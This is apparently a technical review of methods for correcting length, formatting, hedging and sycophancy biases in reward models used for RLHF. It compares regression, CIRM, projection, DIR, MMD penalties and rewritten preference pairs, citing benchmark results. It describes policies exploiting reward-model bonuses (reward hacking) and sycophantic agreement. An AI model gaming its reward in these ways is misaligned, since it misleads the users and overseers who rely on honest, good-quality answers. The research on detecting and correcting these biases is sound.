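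Huang and colleagues applied their regression on length to FsfairX and to an 8-billion-parameter version of GRM. Training on the corrected rewards instead of the originals raised the length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and about 7 for Gemma-2-9B. That win rate reflects a judge's opinion of open-ended answers, but the regression also helped on eight standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and instruction following. DPO lowered the average score on these tests, in one case from 63.69 to 55.28 for Gemma trained with FsfairX, and the regression made the drop smaller.

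Shinoda and colleagues compared CIRM, their neuron edit, with both length corrections, using the reward models FsfairX and the 2-billion-parameter GRM. The table shows the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, then the raw win rate, both in per cent. Before DPO, Llama's win rates were 26.09 and 32.06, and Gemma's were 48.37 and 40.19.

| Language model, reward model | No correction | CIRM | Length penalty | Regression |
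|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GRM | 37.53 / 47.47 | 41.89 / 50.13 | 44.49 / 40.18 | 39.77 / 47.59 |
| Llama, FsfairX | 37.78 / 49.74 | 39.49 / 51.19 | 44.03 / 46.88 | 43.11 / 47.07 |
| Gemma, GRM | 58.77 / 57.24 | 59.19 / 56.62 | 61.52 / 50.04 | 59.92 / 55.55 |
| Gemma, FsfairX | 55.32 / 58.56 | 57.76 / 60.52 | 60.96 / 54.56 | 60.60 / 51.32 |

CIRM raised the length-controlled win rate in all four cases. The simple length penalty raised it more than CIRM did in all four, and regression raised it more in three. But the length penalty lowered the raw win rate in every case, by up to 7.3 points, while CIRM raised it in three.

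Shinoda and colleagues interpret the lower raw win rates as a sign that the older methods penalise long answers too much. That is possible, but the judge's bias towards long answers would also lower the win rates, even if the shorter answers were just as good. With GRM and the length penalty, Llama's answers averaged 1,571 characters, compared with 2,193 after training on uncorrected rewards and 1,968 before any DPO.

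The length-controlled win rate is the better measure for policies whose answers differ so much in length, although it doesn't fully remove the effect of length. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which one model's length-controlled rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed. In the prompting test by Dubois and colleagues, the remaining effect favoured detailed answers, so it probably doesn't explain gains by policies that write less.

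The paper claims that CIRM improves alignment without trade-offs. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o rates answers from 1 to 10, CIRM raised the score in two cases and lowered it in two, never by more than 0.12. With Gemma and GRM, both the MT-Bench score and the raw win rate fell slightly.

### Are the gains larger than the noise?

Shinoda and colleagues report one result per setting, without error bars or repeated training runs. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to about 1.8 points from the choice of instructions alone. Comparing two policies on the same instructions cancels some of this error, but differences between training runs add further error.

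Their test of leaving out one feature's neurons at a time, with Llama and FsfairX, roughly shows how much the results vary. Across the full edit and the five omissions, the length-controlled win rate ranged from 37.06% to 40.02%, which includes the 37.78% from uncorrected labels. The lowest result came from leaving out the 100 neurons chosen for exclamation marks. If the omission caused the whole drop, those neurons would contribute 2.4 points, more than the full edit's gain of 1.7. The six edited runs averaged 38.4%, or 0.6 points above the uncorrected one. The raw win rate looks slightly more consistent, since all six runs beat the uncorrected 49.74%, by an average of 0.7 points.

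Both papers include the combination of Llama, FsfairX and regression. Huang and colleagues report a gain of about 9.5 points, and Shinoda and colleagues report 5.3. Huang's team used a lower learning rate for Llama, which may explain the difference. Both teams still found a clear benefit from the length correction, whereas a gain of 1 or 2 points from CIRM could easily come from the training setup.

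Chance is also the simplest explanation for FsfairX's gains with CIRM, because its labels were hardly less biased after the edit. But the edit might still have improved the labels by making the rewards depend more on content. Individual labels could have changed without affecting how often the longer answer was preferred, if as many switched to the longer answer as to the shorter one.

Results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a language model repeats common misconceptions, give this explanation little support. With FsfairX, the edit lowered Llama's score from 59.21 to 58.89 and raised Gemma's from 59.99 to 60.39. Counting how many of the 60,000 pairs the edit changed would be a more direct check, but the paper doesn't report that number. If the edit changed only a few, the two training sets were nearly identical and the gain is probably noise.

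GRM's 4.4-point gain with Llama is more credible because the edit visibly changed GRM's labels, but the same edited reward model gained only 0.4 points with Gemma.

### Parity with a 70-billion-parameter reward model

Shinoda and colleagues also claim that CIRM makes small reward models comparable to INF, a 70-billion-parameter model, at labeling data for DPO. Llama trained on INF's labels had a length-controlled win rate of 40.63%, a raw win rate of 49.61% and an MT-Bench score of 7.42. With the edited GRM's labels, the figures were 41.89%, 50.13% and 7.53.

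The small reward models were already close to INF before the edit. Llama trained on uncorrected FsfairX labels had a raw win rate of 49.74% and an MT-Bench score of 7.64, both higher than with INF. Gemma's length-controlled win rate was 58.77% with uncorrected GRM and 58.98% with INF. Adding the length penalty to either small reward model also gave both language models higher length-controlled win rates than INF did. So the comparison mainly shows that a larger and more accurate reward model didn't label these data much better.

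CIRM also had little effect on the length of the trained models' answers. On the MT-Bench questions, Gemma's answers averaged 1,323 characters before DPO, 1,538 after training on GRM's uncorrected labels and 1,511 after training on labels corrected with CIRM, so CIRM prevented about an eighth of the increase. When FsfairX supplied the labels, the averages with and without CIRM differed by two characters.

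### Choosing the best of 64 answers

Fein and colleagues tested null-space projection with best-of-N selection instead of training a language model. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated 64 answers to each prompt, and they selected the answer that each of five reward models scored highest before and after the projection. For AlpacaEval, they found the length direction using 293 prompts and tested it on 512 others.

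Among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On GSM8K, it fell from 0.076 to 0.007. The length-controlled win rate improved for four of the five reward models, and average accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Lamparth and colleagues give the results for each reward model and compare projection with regression on length. The AlpacaEval columns show how often the judge preferred the corrected reward model's choice to the uncorrected model's, so 50% means no difference.

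| Reward model | AlpacaEval, projection | AlpacaEval, regression | GSM8K, uncorrected | GSM8K, projection | GSM8K, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 54.4% | 50.4% | 32.8% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 46.2% | 48.7% | 71.5% | 71.3% | 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.5% | 50.1% | 68.3% | 68.5% | 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 51.7% | 48.2% | 71.9% | 71.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 51.8% | 51.2% | 65.8% | 65.7% | 66.2% |

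The entire gain on GSM8K came from DeBERTa, the oldest reward model and the one with the strongest length bias. The average score with the other four was 69.4% both before and after projection. On AlpacaEval, the average win rate with these four was 50.3%, because a loss with the AllenAI model nearly cancelled the small gains with the three Skywork models.

The AllenAI model originally preferred somewhat shorter answers. Projection brought the correlation with length close to zero, but the resulting choices were worse according to the judge. The original preference may have been partly justified, since a 1-billion-parameter model's longer answers may ramble. The removed direction may also have contained information about quality.

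Projection did better than regression on average in both tests. The comparison isn't independent, because both papers have Fein and Lamparth as their first two authors. They also didn't tune the strength of the regression for each reward model. But the AllenAI model's loss of 3.6 points on GSM8K is still a reason for caution about the regression, which left that model favouring longer solutions to the same problem.

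Best-of-64 sampling tests a reward model harder than choosing between two answers does, but it only selects from answers the starting model already writes. It can't show what happens when the language model learns to produce more of the features the reward model favours.

### Does correcting one bias strengthen another?

Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one bias can push a policy towards another, an effect they call reward bias substitution. This can happen because spurious features tend to occur together. For instance, answers that hedge are often longer because qualifications add words.

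A simple case shows how this works. Suppose a reward is the sum of an answer's length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations, and that these vary across the starting model's answers according to a normal distribution. If a correction removes length from the reward, the best policy under the KL penalty changes its average of any other feature by

−ρ / β

where ρ is that feature's correlation with length among the starting model's answers. With β at 2 and a correlation of −0.5 between confidence and length, removing the length bonus raises average confidence by 0.25 standard deviations. If quality correlates with length at 0.3, average quality falls by 0.15. For a different starting model whose longer answers tend to be worse, with a correlation of −0.3, the same correction would raise quality by 0.15.

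Benchmarks provably can't guarantee a successful correction, because the outcome depends on correlations in the starting model's own answers, and a fixed set of benchmark answers doesn't reveal them.

The word "substitution" is somewhat misleading here, because the reward for confidence never changes. Confidence rises because the policy no longer gets extra reward for the long answers in which it hedges. Under the paper's formal definition, any change in another spurious feature counts as redirection, even a decrease. In the proof's example of harmful substitution, the other spurious feature becomes less common after the correction. The size and direction of each change are therefore more informative than the label.

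Lamparth and colleagues looked for the effect by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. They trained for 600 steps on UltraFeedback prompts, with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They deducted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens and ran each setting with four random seeds.

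| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, multiple choice | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, free answers | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
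| Right answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

With the larger penalty, the policy wrote shorter answers, expressed more confidence and answered far fewer trivia questions correctly. Training without a penalty caused none of this damage, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain it. The policy's MMLU score stayed stable, which suggests that it hadn't lost its knowledge in general.

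Overconfidence, the gap between average confidence and accuracy, was 24 points without a penalty and 43 points with the larger penalty. Of the 19 added points, 15 came from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence. The experiment doesn't show that rising confidence caused the errors. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure whether the penalised policies refused more questions, or whether confidence explained more of the reward after training.

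The larger penalty also overcorrected the length bias. Unpenalised training had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, and the smaller penalty brought them slightly below their original length. With the smaller penalty, accuracy on TriviaQA was 52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 47% to 57% that includes the unpenalised result. Accuracy clearly fell only with the larger penalty, which made answers 22 tokens shorter than before training. The size of that loss is uncertain because the confidence interval for accuracy was wide, from 29% to 52%.

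The experiment is therefore good evidence that a length penalty can damage something other than length, but weaker evidence that removing only the unjustified part of a length bonus would do the same. It also used only one language model, one reward model and one set of prompts.

Lamparth and colleagues mention similar PPO runs by Miao and colleagues (2025), who used a length penalty with three other language models. The policies' win rates still fell late in training, and their answers showed excessive caution and refusals. Miao and colleagues gave examples of the refusals but didn't compare how often penalised and unpenalised policies refused.

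Sycophancy might also increase when answers get shorter. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts describing a personal conflict. Other Reddit users had judged the writer of each post to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the writer's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the post, so a length penalty could favour endorsement. But when they asked the models for a simple verdict on who was at fault, the verdicts had no reliable relationship with length. Sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO runs either.

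In Shinoda and colleagues' DPO results, Gemma used 0.50 exclamation marks per answer on the MT-Bench questions after learning from GRM's uncorrected labels. The figure was 0.66 with the length penalty, 0.62 with regression and 0.49 with CIRM. The length penalty and regression had both made GRM less likely to label the answer with more exclamation marks as preferred, so the labels alone wouldn't have predicted the increase. However, the increase was at most about one exclamation mark in six answers and came from single training runs, so it may be noise.

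A survey by Lamparth and colleagues covers 30 works on correcting biases in preference learning, including the regression and projection papers. None reports enough about other features of the resulting policies to rule out substitution. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each correction on at least two different starting models and measuring the answers' length, confidence and sycophancy as well as their quality. Shinoda and colleagues counted five features after DPO, but not confidence or sycophancy.

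### The missing test under online reinforcement learning

None of the papers on regression, CIRM, SteerRM or projection reports training a language model online, where the corrected reward model would score new answers as the language model changes. The GRPO runs were online but used a hand-chosen length penalty. Li and colleagues used a length-corrected critic for mathematics, but it relied on correctness labels.

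Success with DPO or best-of-N may not carry over to online training. CIRM left most of GRM's bonus for rich style in place. Its small correction may change some labels when five answers have similar scores, but an online policy could keep adding formatting to raise its reward through the remaining bonus. A policy trained on projected rewards could likewise exploit whatever the reward model still overvalued.

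Another problem with regression is that it estimates the length bonus from a particular set of answers. Suppose the starting model rarely writes more than 2,000 characters and the fitted curve is flat beyond that point, while the reward model's actual bonus keeps rising. A policy could then increase its reward by writing 3,000 characters. Refitting the curve during training would account for these longer answers, but it would also change the reward the policy is learning from. If the policy's longer answers had become better by then, the new curve would subtract some of that improvement along with the length bonus.

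## How do training-time fixes work, and how do they compare?

A training-time fix changes what a reward model learns. Developers can rewrite the preference pairs, add a penalty to the loss, or split the reward into parts and keep only one. They need the model's weights and usually its training data, and they have to repeat the work for each new reward model. But researchers have tested several of these fixes with PPO, which they have not yet done for the main inference-time methods.

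### Comparing answers of equal length

To separate length from quality in the labels, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, write new pairs in which both answers have about the same length:

1. Select pairs whose preferred answer is clearly longer. The researchers sampled 50,000 from a collection of 699,000.
2. Have GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers in two ways. One kind of rewrite keeps the meaning and changes the length, for instance by deleting filler. The other keeps the length and changes the content, for instance by removing a detail.
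3. Score the originals and the rewrites that changed only length with a reward model. If its preference reverses in more than half of the comparisons, treat the pair as length-biased. This happened in 47% of pairs.
4. For those pairs, train on the reversed comparisons, and on comparisons in which an original answer beats a version of the same length with worse content.

The toy reward model gives 2 points for correctness and 0.01 per word, so a wrong answer of 400 words beats a right one of 100 words, 4.0 to 3.0. If GPT-4o-mini cuts the wrong answer to 100 words, it scores 1.0 and loses. The new training pair contains this short version and the right answer, with the right answer labeled as better. The full procedure produced 412,286 comparisons.

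The new label comes from the reward model, so it can reverse an original dataset label that favored the longer answer. This makes sense only if the reward model ranks answers well by content when their lengths match.

A more basic limit of equal-length pairs is that they don't directly train a biased reward model to drop its length bonus, though they can keep a new model from learning one. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. In the toy example, the length bonus adds 1.0 to both rewards and cancels out of that difference, so changing the bonus per word would not change the loss.

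Kim and colleagues tested reward models on pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. A public 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the answer people preferred in 24.9% of these pairs. Fine-tuning it with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, barely changed this figure (24.8%). Fine-tuning the whole network raised it to 49.3%, perhaps because doing so changed the model enough to erase its old preference for longer answers.

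However, 49.3% is what guessing would score. The same model's RewardBench average rose from 48.6% to 50.6%, where chance is 50%, and its Chat score fell from 71.8% to 49.1%. Like DeBERTa after the length projection, the model seems to have had little besides length to rely on.

It is therefore surprising that the reward model worked so well in training. With PPO on the original rewards, a 3-billion-parameter policy had a length-controlled win rate of 18.97% against Llama-2-7B-chat. With the fine-tuned reward model, this rose to 37.18%, the raw win rate rose from 28.45% to 32.55%, and the answers became about half as long. Shorter answers can't fully explain the improvement, because another policy with even shorter answers had a length-controlled win rate of only 12.19%. The reward model may have learned something useful that the benchmarks don't measure, but Kim and colleagues don't identify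 it.

### Writing a bias into the losing answer

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) tries to discover biases as well as remove them. It trains a language model, the explainer, to describe why a reward model scored one of two answers higher. To test each description, a rewriter adds the described behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The description passes if the first edit raises the reward and the second lowers it. DPO on passed and failed descriptions then improves the explainer. For the reward model FsfairX, the smallest explainer's pass rate rose from 32% to 48%.

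To find biases, He et al. ran the explainer on 50 preference pairs per reward model. They kept descriptions that passed both tests on pairs where the reward model disagreed with people. For RM-Mistral-7B, this left six suspected biases: padding, polished language, repeating the user's context, widening the scope, decisive wording and precise statements of uncertainty.

GPT-4o then wrote these behaviours into the rejected answers and left the preferred ones unchanged. A second GPT-4o call discarded pairs in which the preferred answer was no longer better. This left 528 to 811 targeted pairs per reward model, which the researchers mixed with an equal number of ordinary pairs for fine-tuning. As a control, they fine-tuned each model on the same amount of ordinary data only.

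The table gives accuracy in per cent before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on ordinary data, and after fine-tuning on the targeted mixture. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to biases, and JudgeBench tests general judgement.

| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
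| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

On RewardHackBench, the control of ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of each model's gain. The targeted pairs contributed more on JudgeBiasBench, where they produced most of the improvement in the two older models. Skywork, the most recent model, gained at most about one point from either kind of data.

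Training on pairs where only the losing answer shows a behaviour can turn the reward model's bonus for that behaviour into a penalty. Suppose the winning answer leads by 2 points on content, and the model adds a bonus b to the losing answer for polished language. The loss on this pair is 0.31 when b is 1, 0.13 when b is 0, and 0.05 when b is −1. The loss on such pairs keeps falling as b drops below zero, although the ordinary pairs in the training data may limit how far b drops. Putting the polished language in the winning answer instead in half of these pairs would make zero the best value.

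Such a penalty would do the most harm to statements of uncertainty, because several recent reward models already penalise hedging too much. He and colleagues report no test that would reveal over-correction.

The rewriter may also introduce its own bias. In every targeted pair, GPT-4o wrote part of the losing answer and none of the winning one, so a reward model could lower its loss by recognising GPT-4o's editing. Kim and colleagues' comparisons between an original answer and a worse version of the same length have the same flaw. Reber and colleagues rewrote each answer twice for this reason when they measured the effects of attributes. Rewriting both answers in each training pair would be a similar safeguard.

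He and colleagues trained no language model on the improved rewards.

### A penalty for scoring long and short answers differently

Changing the loss avoids the need for rewritten answers. Wang and colleagues divide answers into groups by length and penalise the reward model when its scores are distributed differently from one group to another:

loss = preference loss + λ Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′)

P_m is the distribution of rewards in length group m, the sum runs over pairs of groups, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are. Its square is

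MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

where a and a′ are independent draws from P, b and b′ are independent draws from Q, and k measures similarity. With k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2), two equal rewards have a similarity of 1 and two distant ones a similarity near 0.

Suppose half of the answers in each group are correct. The toy reward model gives short answers 1 or 3 points and long answers 4 or 6. Two rewards from the same group have an average similarity of 0.57, and two from different groups have an average of 0.16. The squared discrepancy is therefore 0.57 + 0.57 − 0.31, or about 0.82. Without the length bonus, both groups score 0 or 2 and the discrepancy is zero. Unlike a correlation, the measure would also detect a difference in spread between groups with the same average.

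The penalty goes wrong when quality varies with length. If 80% of long answers and 40% of short ones are correct, a reward based only on correctness still has a squared discrepancy of 0.28. The loss would push the model to undervalue correctness, or to penalise length, until the two groups' rewards matched.

Wang and colleagues therefore also test a conditional version, which compares lengths separately among preferred answers and among rejected ones. If every preferred answer is correct and every rejected one is wrong, this version penalises a length bonus but not a reward based only on correctness. Real labels track quality less closely, partly because the labellers may have liked length. The estimate of the discrepancy is also noisy because the groups are small. With 30 length groups and 128 pairs per training step, each group contains only eight or nine answers on average.

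The choice between the conditional and unconditional versions of the penalty can matter more than the penalty itself. In one experiment, researchers altered review datasets so that positive reviews always mentioned a particular topic, then trained policies to classify the reviews. On restaurant reviews, the conditional penalty cut the price bias score from 18.9 to 0.5 and raised accuracy from 71% to 99%. On film reviews, it cut the average bias size from 18.2 to 6.2, but accuracy on reviews that mentioned the topic fell from 74% to 58%, not far above guessing. The unconditional penalty raised that accuracy to 88% but left an average bias size of 11.7.

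They also grouped training examples by the age, gender and race terms they contained. When names merely hinted at a person's gender and race, the average influence of these characteristics on the trained policy's decisions fell from 0.224 to 0.158 with the conditional penalty and 0.107 with the unconditional one. The main inference-time papers don't test this kind of bias.

### Hiding length from a classifier

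*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIR, a method that trains the reward model to predict preferences while penalising mutual information between its final hidden states and an unwanted feature, such as length. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reveals about another, whether or not the relation is linear. The reward is computed from the final hidden state alone, so it can't contain information about length that the hidden state lacks.

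Computing mutual information exactly is impractical, so DIR estimates an upper limit with a small classifier. The classifier receives the difference between the two answers' hidden states and predicts whether the preferred answer is the longer one. For pair i, the penalty is

log q(bᵢ | Δhᵢ) − average over j of log q(bⱼ | Δhᵢ)

where Δhᵢ is the difference in hidden states, bᵢ is the true label (longer or shorter), q is the classifier's probability, and j runs over all pairs in the batch. If half of the preferred answers are longer and the classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.9, the first term is −0.11, the second averages −1.20, and the penalty is 1.10. If the classifier can only guess, both terms are −0.69 and the penalty is zero. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model so that the classifier fails.

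This is stricter than requiring that the reward not depend on length. As the projection experiments showed, a hidden state can encode length while the scalar head gives it no weight, and DIR penalises that harmless information too. InfoRM, an earlier method, is broader still because it compresses the hidden state without targeting a specific bias. The idea is that compression should keep what predicts preferences and remove other details.

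At its default strength, DIR corrects only part of the bias. The correlation between length and reward on RM-Bench was 0.533 with standard training and 0.468 with DIR. In another experiment, on HelpSteer3 data, DIR targeting length closed 10% of the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy in one setting and 16% in another. SteerRM closed 21% to 43% of the gap in its six models, though it targeted formatting and started from different reward models.

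Multiplying the penalty by ten had a much larger effect. Accuracy on RM-Bench was then 74.9% on Easy, 71.3% on Normal and 64.4% on Hard. Li and colleagues call this over-correction because accuracy on RewardBench fell sharply. On RM-Bench, however, Easy accuracy was still above Hard accuracy, so the model had kept a small preference for rich style. Normal accuracy was 2.3 points lower than at the default strength. The damage looks more like lost information about content than a reversed bias, as one would expect from removing everything in the hidden state that predicts length.

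The researchers also tested formatting by planting false labels in the data. Only 0.7% of the training pairs favoured a bold answer over an identical plain one, and 1.4% favoured a list. With standard training, these pairs were enough to make the reward model prefer bold answers 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. DIR reduced these rates to 51.2% and 52.0%. It also raised accuracy on three sections of RewardBench but lowered it on the fourth, from 98.3% to 93.0%.

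Deleting the false pairs removed the bias equally well, but lowered accuracy on all four sections by 4 to 8 points. Li and colleagues conclude that deletion harms learning. But losing about 2% of the data, all of it mislabelled, seems unlikely to lower accuracy that much, so the drop may instead be due to variation of several points between training runs. In that case, some of DIR's gains on the same benchmark could also be due to chance.

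### Splitting the reward in two

ODIN (Chen et al., 2024) gives the reward model two linear heads that read the same hidden state. Training fits the sum of their outputs to the preference labels, pushes one head's output to correlate with response length, and pushes the other's correlation with length towards zero. Developers then discard the length head and use the other head's output as the reward.

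In the toy data, the desired split would give one head 0.01 points per word and the other 2 points for correctness. But with equal numbers of long and short answers, 80% and 40% of them correct, the second head's output correlates with length at 0.41. To bring that correlation to zero, the second head has to deduct 0.8 points from every long answer. The length head can offset this by raising its bonus for long answers from 3.0 to 3.8 points, so the sum still fits the labels perfectly. After the length head is removed, a correct long answer scores 1.2 and a correct short one 2.0. Score calibration made the same 0.8-point error on this data, so moving the correction into training didn't avoid it.

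Preference data alone isn't enough to determine which split is right, so the recovery proof by Ng and colleagues needs extra conditions, such as a measured proxy for the spurious variables.

Kim and colleagues rebuilt ODIN on their 3-billion-parameter model for comparison. It was right on 46.3% of the pairs in which the preferred answer was much shorter, close to their own method's result. But the policy trained on its rewards had a length-controlled win rate of 12.19%, below the 16.97% of the policy before PPO. This is weak evidence against ODIN, because a team testing a rival method may not find its best settings. The result again shows that two reward models with similar measured length bias can produce very different policies.

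### Planted phrases and natural sycophancy

Wang et al. and Li et al. both study sycophancy by adding the words "Yes, you are right." to some answers. A program can find this phrase wherever it appears, so the fix always has correct labels, but natural agreement has no such marker.

In Wang and colleagues' training data, the user suggests an answer and adds "but I'm really not sure". The phrase appears in the preferred answer with 80% probability and otherwise in the rejected one. After PPO, they sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.67% of prompts with the standard reward model, 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one.

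The measure exaggerates the change. If every answer had the same independent chance of containing the phrase, a rate of 19.78% would mean that chance was 96.8%, because 0.968 to the 50th power is about 0.2. The standard model's rate would mean a chance of 99.8%. Answers to the same prompt aren't independent, so the phrase may have become much rarer than this estimate suggests, but the published figure isn't enough to tell.

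The user's suggestion in these prompts is also always correct, so a policy that stops saying "Yes, you are right" hasn't become more honest. The experiment shows that the penalty can weaken a link between a phrase and reward, but it doesn't test agreement with a false claim.

Li and colleagues planted the phrase in answers from HelpSteer3, varying how many pairs contained it and how often it appeared in the preferred answer. They then tested each reward model on ordinary pairs and on the same pairs with the phrase added to the worse answer. The table shows accuracy on both versions when 80% of training pairs contained the phrase.

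| Phrase in the preferred answer | Standard training | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 82.3 → 90.7 | 89.5 → 91.9 | 88.0 → 92.2 |
| 50% of the time | 86.3 → 85.3 | 86.3 → 87.5 | 86.2 → 90.3 |
| 70% of the time | 86.4 → 79.7 | 86.4 → 84.0 | 87.2 → 86.2 |

Standard training on data where the phrase usually accompanied preferred answers produced a reward model that lost 6.7 points when the phrase appeared in worse answers. With DIR, the model lost 1.0 point.

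A reward model that ignored the phrase would have the same accuracy on both versions. By that standard DIR does less well. When the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers, and so carried no information, DIR's accuracy still rose by 4.1 points when the phrase appeared in worse answers. The reward model had apparently learned to penalise it. Across all nine settings in the paper, accuracy changed by an average of 3.5 points with standard training, 3.0 with DIR and 1.7 with InfoRM, which isn't told which feature to remove. DIR had the highest accuracy on the altered pairs in eight of the nine settings, but penalising the phrase raises accuracy on those pairs, because the phrase never appears in the better answer.

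Removing two biases at once weakened the protection against each. When 40% of pairs contained the phrase and 70% of those phrases were in preferred answers, DIR targeting only sycophancy scored 88.6% on the altered pairs. Adding a length penalty lowered the score to 84.4%, compared with 82.6% for standard training.

RewardHackBench also has a category for sycophancy, which is closer to the natural problem. Fine-tuning by He and colleagues raised accuracy there by 3.8 points for FsfairX and 1.0 for RM-Mistral, but lowered it by 2.4 for Skywork. The percentages are consistent with a category of 210 comparisons, so RM-Mistral's gain would be two comparisons. The control, fine-tuning on ordinary data alone, lowered all three models' scores by 2.4 to 5.2 points. The targeted pairs helped relative to that control, although none of the six behaviours listed for RM-Mistral was agreement with a false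 claim.

None of these experiments tests whether the reward model still accepts correct suggestions, which is where projection did most of its damage. In principle, training has one advantage over a fixed edit, because its labels can indicate which answer is correct. Developers could present each question once with a right suggestion and once with a wrong one, and label the correct answer as preferred both times. Agreeing with the user would then be preferred only when the user was right. The reward model could learn this rule on questions where it can recognise the correct answer, but would still have to guess on the others.

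### Both kinds of fix on the same policy

Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison, testing the fixed length penalty alongside several training-time fixes. They trained two language models with PPO on the same 20,000 prompts. The table shows the average score on nine tests of knowledge, reasoning, code and instruction following.

| Reward used for PPO | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-SFT |
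|---|---|---|
| none (before PPO) | 62.83 | 55.68 |
| Skywork, uncorrected | 63.31 | 56.94 |
| length penalty | 61.36 | 56.54 |
| InfoRM | 62.80 | 55.34 |
| DIR | 66.20 | 59.25 |

DIR beat the length penalty by 4.8 and 2.7 points. On the first language model the penalty left the policy worse than before PPO.

Most of DIR's average improvement over Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before PPO comes from one test, TriviaQA, where the score rose from 32.64 to 55.86. Without TriviaQA, the average gain falls from 3.4 points to 0.9. PPO on general instructions is unlikely to teach the model so many new facts, so it may simply have started answering in a form that the scoring accepts. DIR's lead over the length penalty depends less on TriviaQA and is still 4.4 points without it.

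The penalty's results are erratic. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it scored 75.97 on GSM8K, compared with 84.61 for the uncorrected Skywork reward, but 78.90 on the reading test RACE, compared with 53.89 for Skywork. With the other language model, the two rewards differed by at most 1.5 points on either test. The penalty also used a fixed strength that another team had chosen for FsfairX. A tuned penalty, or regression, might have done better.

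DIR's policies also did well with automated judges. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DIR had a length-controlled win rate of 19.66% on AlpacaEval, compared with 13.21% for the uncorrected Skywork reward. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the judge preferred DIR's answers to the starting model's 54.3% of the time, and their average length fell from 754 tokens to 679. When Li and colleagues added the penalty for length information to DPO, win rates against the starting models rose from 44.1% to 49.1% and from 38.6% to 45.3%. Both stayed below 50%, so DIR reduced the harm that DPO did in this setup but did not make the models better than the starting ones.

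Wang and colleagues tuned the length penalty by training 56 policies from the same starting model with a standard reward model, using seven penalty strengths (including zero) and different PPO settings. They compared these with 60 policies trained on rewards regularised by MMD. In plots of win rate, both versions of MMD did better, on average and among the best policies at each length. The 60 policies drew on 15 different reward models, while the 56 appear to have shared one. Picking the best from a more varied set could favour MMD by chance, but that wouldn't explain its higher average win rate.

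Both experiments therefore favour retraining over a flat deduction for length. Neither included regression, CIRM, SteerRM or projection, so they don't show how retraining compares with these more precise inference-time methods. Although RewardHackBench comes from a paper on HARVE, a method that edits the reward head directly, He and colleagues don't compare HARVE with their fine-tuning.

### What each kind offers for each bias

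| Bias and type of fix | Evidence | Labels and compute | Access | Known side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, inference-time | Regression closed 94% of GRM's Easy–Hard gap; length-controlled win rates rose by about 1 to 10 points after DPO | A few hundred scored answers; seconds on a CPU | Scores only | Over-corrected FsfairX; removes quality that goes with length |
| Length, training-time | DIR and MMD beat a length penalty under PPO; rewritten pairs doubled a small policy's length-controlled win rate | Length labels for preference pairs; DIR took 67 minutes on 8 GPUs, standard training 50 | Weights and preference data | Near-chance accuracy in Kim and colleagues' reward models; lost accuracy at high penalty strength |
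| Formatting, inference-time | SteerRM closed 21% to 43% of the Easy–Hard gap | 500 matched pairs, minutes on 4 GPUs, and a sparse autoencoder | Hidden states | Normal accuracy fell by about 1 point |
| Formatting, training-time | DIR removed planted preferences for bold type and lists | Format labels and full retraining | Weights and preference data | One RewardBench section fell by 5.3 points |
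| Hedging, inference-time | Projection cut the average accuracy loss from 22.6 points to under 2 | Matched pairs; no extra cost per answer | Final hidden states and head | Weaker preference for direct answers that are right |
| Hedging, training-time | No separate result; He and colleagues treated decisive wording and stated uncertainty as biases | 528 to 811 targeted pairs and a short fine-tuning run | Weights | Could penalise useful caveats |
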